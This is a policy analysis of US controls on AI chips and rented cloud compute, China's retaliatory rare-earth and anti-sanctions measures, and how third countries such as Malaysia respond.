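China, Russia's largest supplier, doesn't fit Early's finding about allies because it is America's main rival. But profit still explains much of its trade with Russia, since Chinese sellers charged Russia far more than their other customers. The Netherlands and Japan are also exceptions, because they are allies that gave up profitable sales. Early's findings describe what traders tend to do when their governments don't intervene, and the Dutch and Japanese governments eventually did.

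### Network hubs and ways around them

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state gains power when much of the world's business passes through a few hubs under its legal authority, because it can cut others off from those hubs and watch what passes through them.

Washington can both monitor dollar payments and cut others off from them, which helps explain why its threat to foreign banks worked so quickly. With AI chips, it mainly has the power to cut others off. It can effectively block sales at Nvidia and TSMC, but once a server has shipped, American officials depend on local inspectors, paperwork and the buyer's honesty to monitor it.

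Farrell and Newman also warn that using this power drives others to build alternatives to the hubs, as with China's push for domestic chipmaking equipment. Tan, who examined both sides of the debate over cloud controls, notes that the United States can use its power over rented chips only once, so using it early gives up future leverage.

There is much less evidence that third countries are seeking alternatives to American chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written in early 2025, predicted that middle-tier countries might develop a modest AI industry of their own, dependent on neither great power. It forecast a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" away from Washington, so the lack of an open break doesn't refute the forecast. But even G42, which is well funded, has mostly looked to other American chip designers.

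### China's warnings and mineral controls

In April 2025 China's commerce ministry said it would take "reciprocal countermeasures" against any country that made a deal with Washington at China's expense, Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia still signed its trade agreement with the United States six months later.

China has more leverage in minerals, since it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan. It began controlling exports of certain rare earths in April 2025 and announced much broader controls that October, partly in response to an American rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. These also covered foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*.

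Beijing used an American method in its October controls, claiming authority over goods made in other countries as the US foreign direct product rule does. Jones Day (2025) points out that the controls also covered affiliates of listed companies, much as the American subsidiary rule did. If the controls took effect, a Dutch toolmaker that used Chinese magnets might need permission from Beijing as well as The Hague.

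The two governments together suspended these rules for a year in November 2025. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that other Chinese restrictions on rare earths and critical minerals stayed in force.

After BIS announced the rule on rented chips, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both ministries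 directed their criticism at Washington, perhaps because China wants Malaysia and Singapore to keep hosting its companies.

China had not carried out its threat by 24 November. That day, eight days after the BIS announcement, it extended another concession, the suspension of a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January (People's Daily, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The wider trade truce also ends in January, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Beijing can therefore retaliate early in 2027 just by letting its suspensions lapse.

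### Punishing companies that obey Washington

China has also built up laws against companies that follow American rules. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance would risk breaking Chinese law, including the anti-foreign sanctions law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Fortune reported that BIS removed a reference to the use of Huawei chips "anywhere in the world", but there is no evidence that it did so because of the Chinese threat.

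In April 2026 the Chinese government issued much more detailed regulations, which the law firm Reed Smith describes. Officials first declare that a foreign measure is an improper use of jurisdiction abroad. They can then:

- put foreign companies and people that help carry it out on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and restrict their trade
- order a particular company not to comply
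- fine a company that disobeys such an order

A Chinese company that suffers losses can also sue in a Chinese court, for example if an operator in Johor evicts it because of the American rule. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's compute in contracts of five to seven years, Tan writes, so the damages could be large. An operator with no staff, property or business in China could ignore a judgment against it fairly safely, but one with a Chinese parent company would find that much harder.

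Beijing has started to use these powers, though not yet over chips as far as the public record shows. On 2 May 2026 it barred companies in China, including subsidiaries of foreign ones, from complying with American sanctions on five refineries. This was the first such order under its 2021 blocking rules, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). According to China's commerce ministry, the government has also applied the April regulations to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese company, and barred anyone from assisting with parts of it.

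### Huawei chips and Chinese tenants

China has had little success offering its own chips to third countries. Seer and Tseng report in *Courting the “compute neutrals”* that Malaysia planned to use Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI project, but distanced itself from the plan in May 2025 after the BIS guidance. It had signed several cooperation agreements with China only a month earlier. By going ahead, Malaysia would have risked its access to Nvidia chips, and China's own chip shortage meant that the Huawei chips might never have arrived.

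China's money and customers matter more to Malaysia. CSIS reported a forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027, equal to about 45 percent of what the country had in late 2026. Chinese companies also build data centres in Malaysia. Seer and Tseng describe one with Nvidia's Blackwell chips that China's GDS developed with Malaysia's YTL. A Chinese-built data centre can therefore be just as exposed to American controls as any other.

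Seer and Tseng call Malaysia a "compute neutral", a country that both powers court and that belongs to neither side. In practice it has followed Washington on chips and kept its ties with China on most other matters. In parliament on 1 December, Anwar Ibrahim defended Chinese investment but also justified accepting American conditions on American chipmakers, saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, The Straits Times reported.

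### The third countries' case

Tan points out that cloud controls extend American authority to data centres in other countries, and that those countries lose revenue and relationships as a result. The host countries have no vote on the rules and usually no say in drafting them. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and an American licensing office can now decide how much of that capacity gets its chips.

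The AI Diffusion Rule limited middle-tier countries' compute and was meant to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier. CSIS gives the best account of why this causes resentment. Few of these countries were likely to build a leading AI model, but they could still object to being forbidden to try.

Third countries also object to unequal treatment. The Diffusion Rule's middle tier included the Baltic states, despite their support for American security policy, and put Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Malaysian firms have a newer grievance because the November rule exempts American companies.

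The complaint about changing rules is probably the strongest. CSIS found that American export controls grew by almost a thousand pages in the 30 months before early 2025. In May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could continue ongoing activity if they otherwise followed the regulations (BIS 2026). Six months later it told those with large Chinese tenants to get a licence. After such a change, a government that has just persuaded its companies to comply will find it harder to persuade them again.

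### The American reply

Washington's basic argument is that these chips are American-controlled, so a seller may set conditions and a country that dislikes them can refuse the chips. This is legally reasonable, but it does little to reassure a country that has no other supplier.

Supporters of cloud controls also argue that unrestricted rentals undermine the ban on selling the chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to Tan. Appealing to sovereignty doesn't rebut this argument, because the American controls would fail if every host state could decide for itself who may rent the chips.

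American officials can defend unequal treatment by pointing to diversion. They can't inspect every data centre, so they limit how many chips go to places where many have gone missing. That justifies stricter rules for Malaysia than for Finland. It does less to justify the better terms the UAE got, and it doesn't justify leaving Malaysia without a way to earn the same terms.

BIS's May guidance answered the complaint about changing rules by pointing out that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers wasn't new. That reply is only partly convincing, because the November requirement for rentals was new.

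How much Washington should worry about the resentment depends partly on how soon AI becomes decisive. CSIS acknowledges that American officials might accept losing some friends if human-level AI is two or three years away. But they will need Malaysia's cooperation many more times if the competition lasts for decades.

Seer and Tseng propose that Malaysia and the United States agree on a framework under which data centres disclose their suppliers and final customers, with a whitelist for trusted ones. Malaysia would get a clearer standard to meet, and the United States would get information it now struggles to collect. Chinese tenants would probably object to the disclosure, and Malaysia would have to decide how many of them it was willing to lose.
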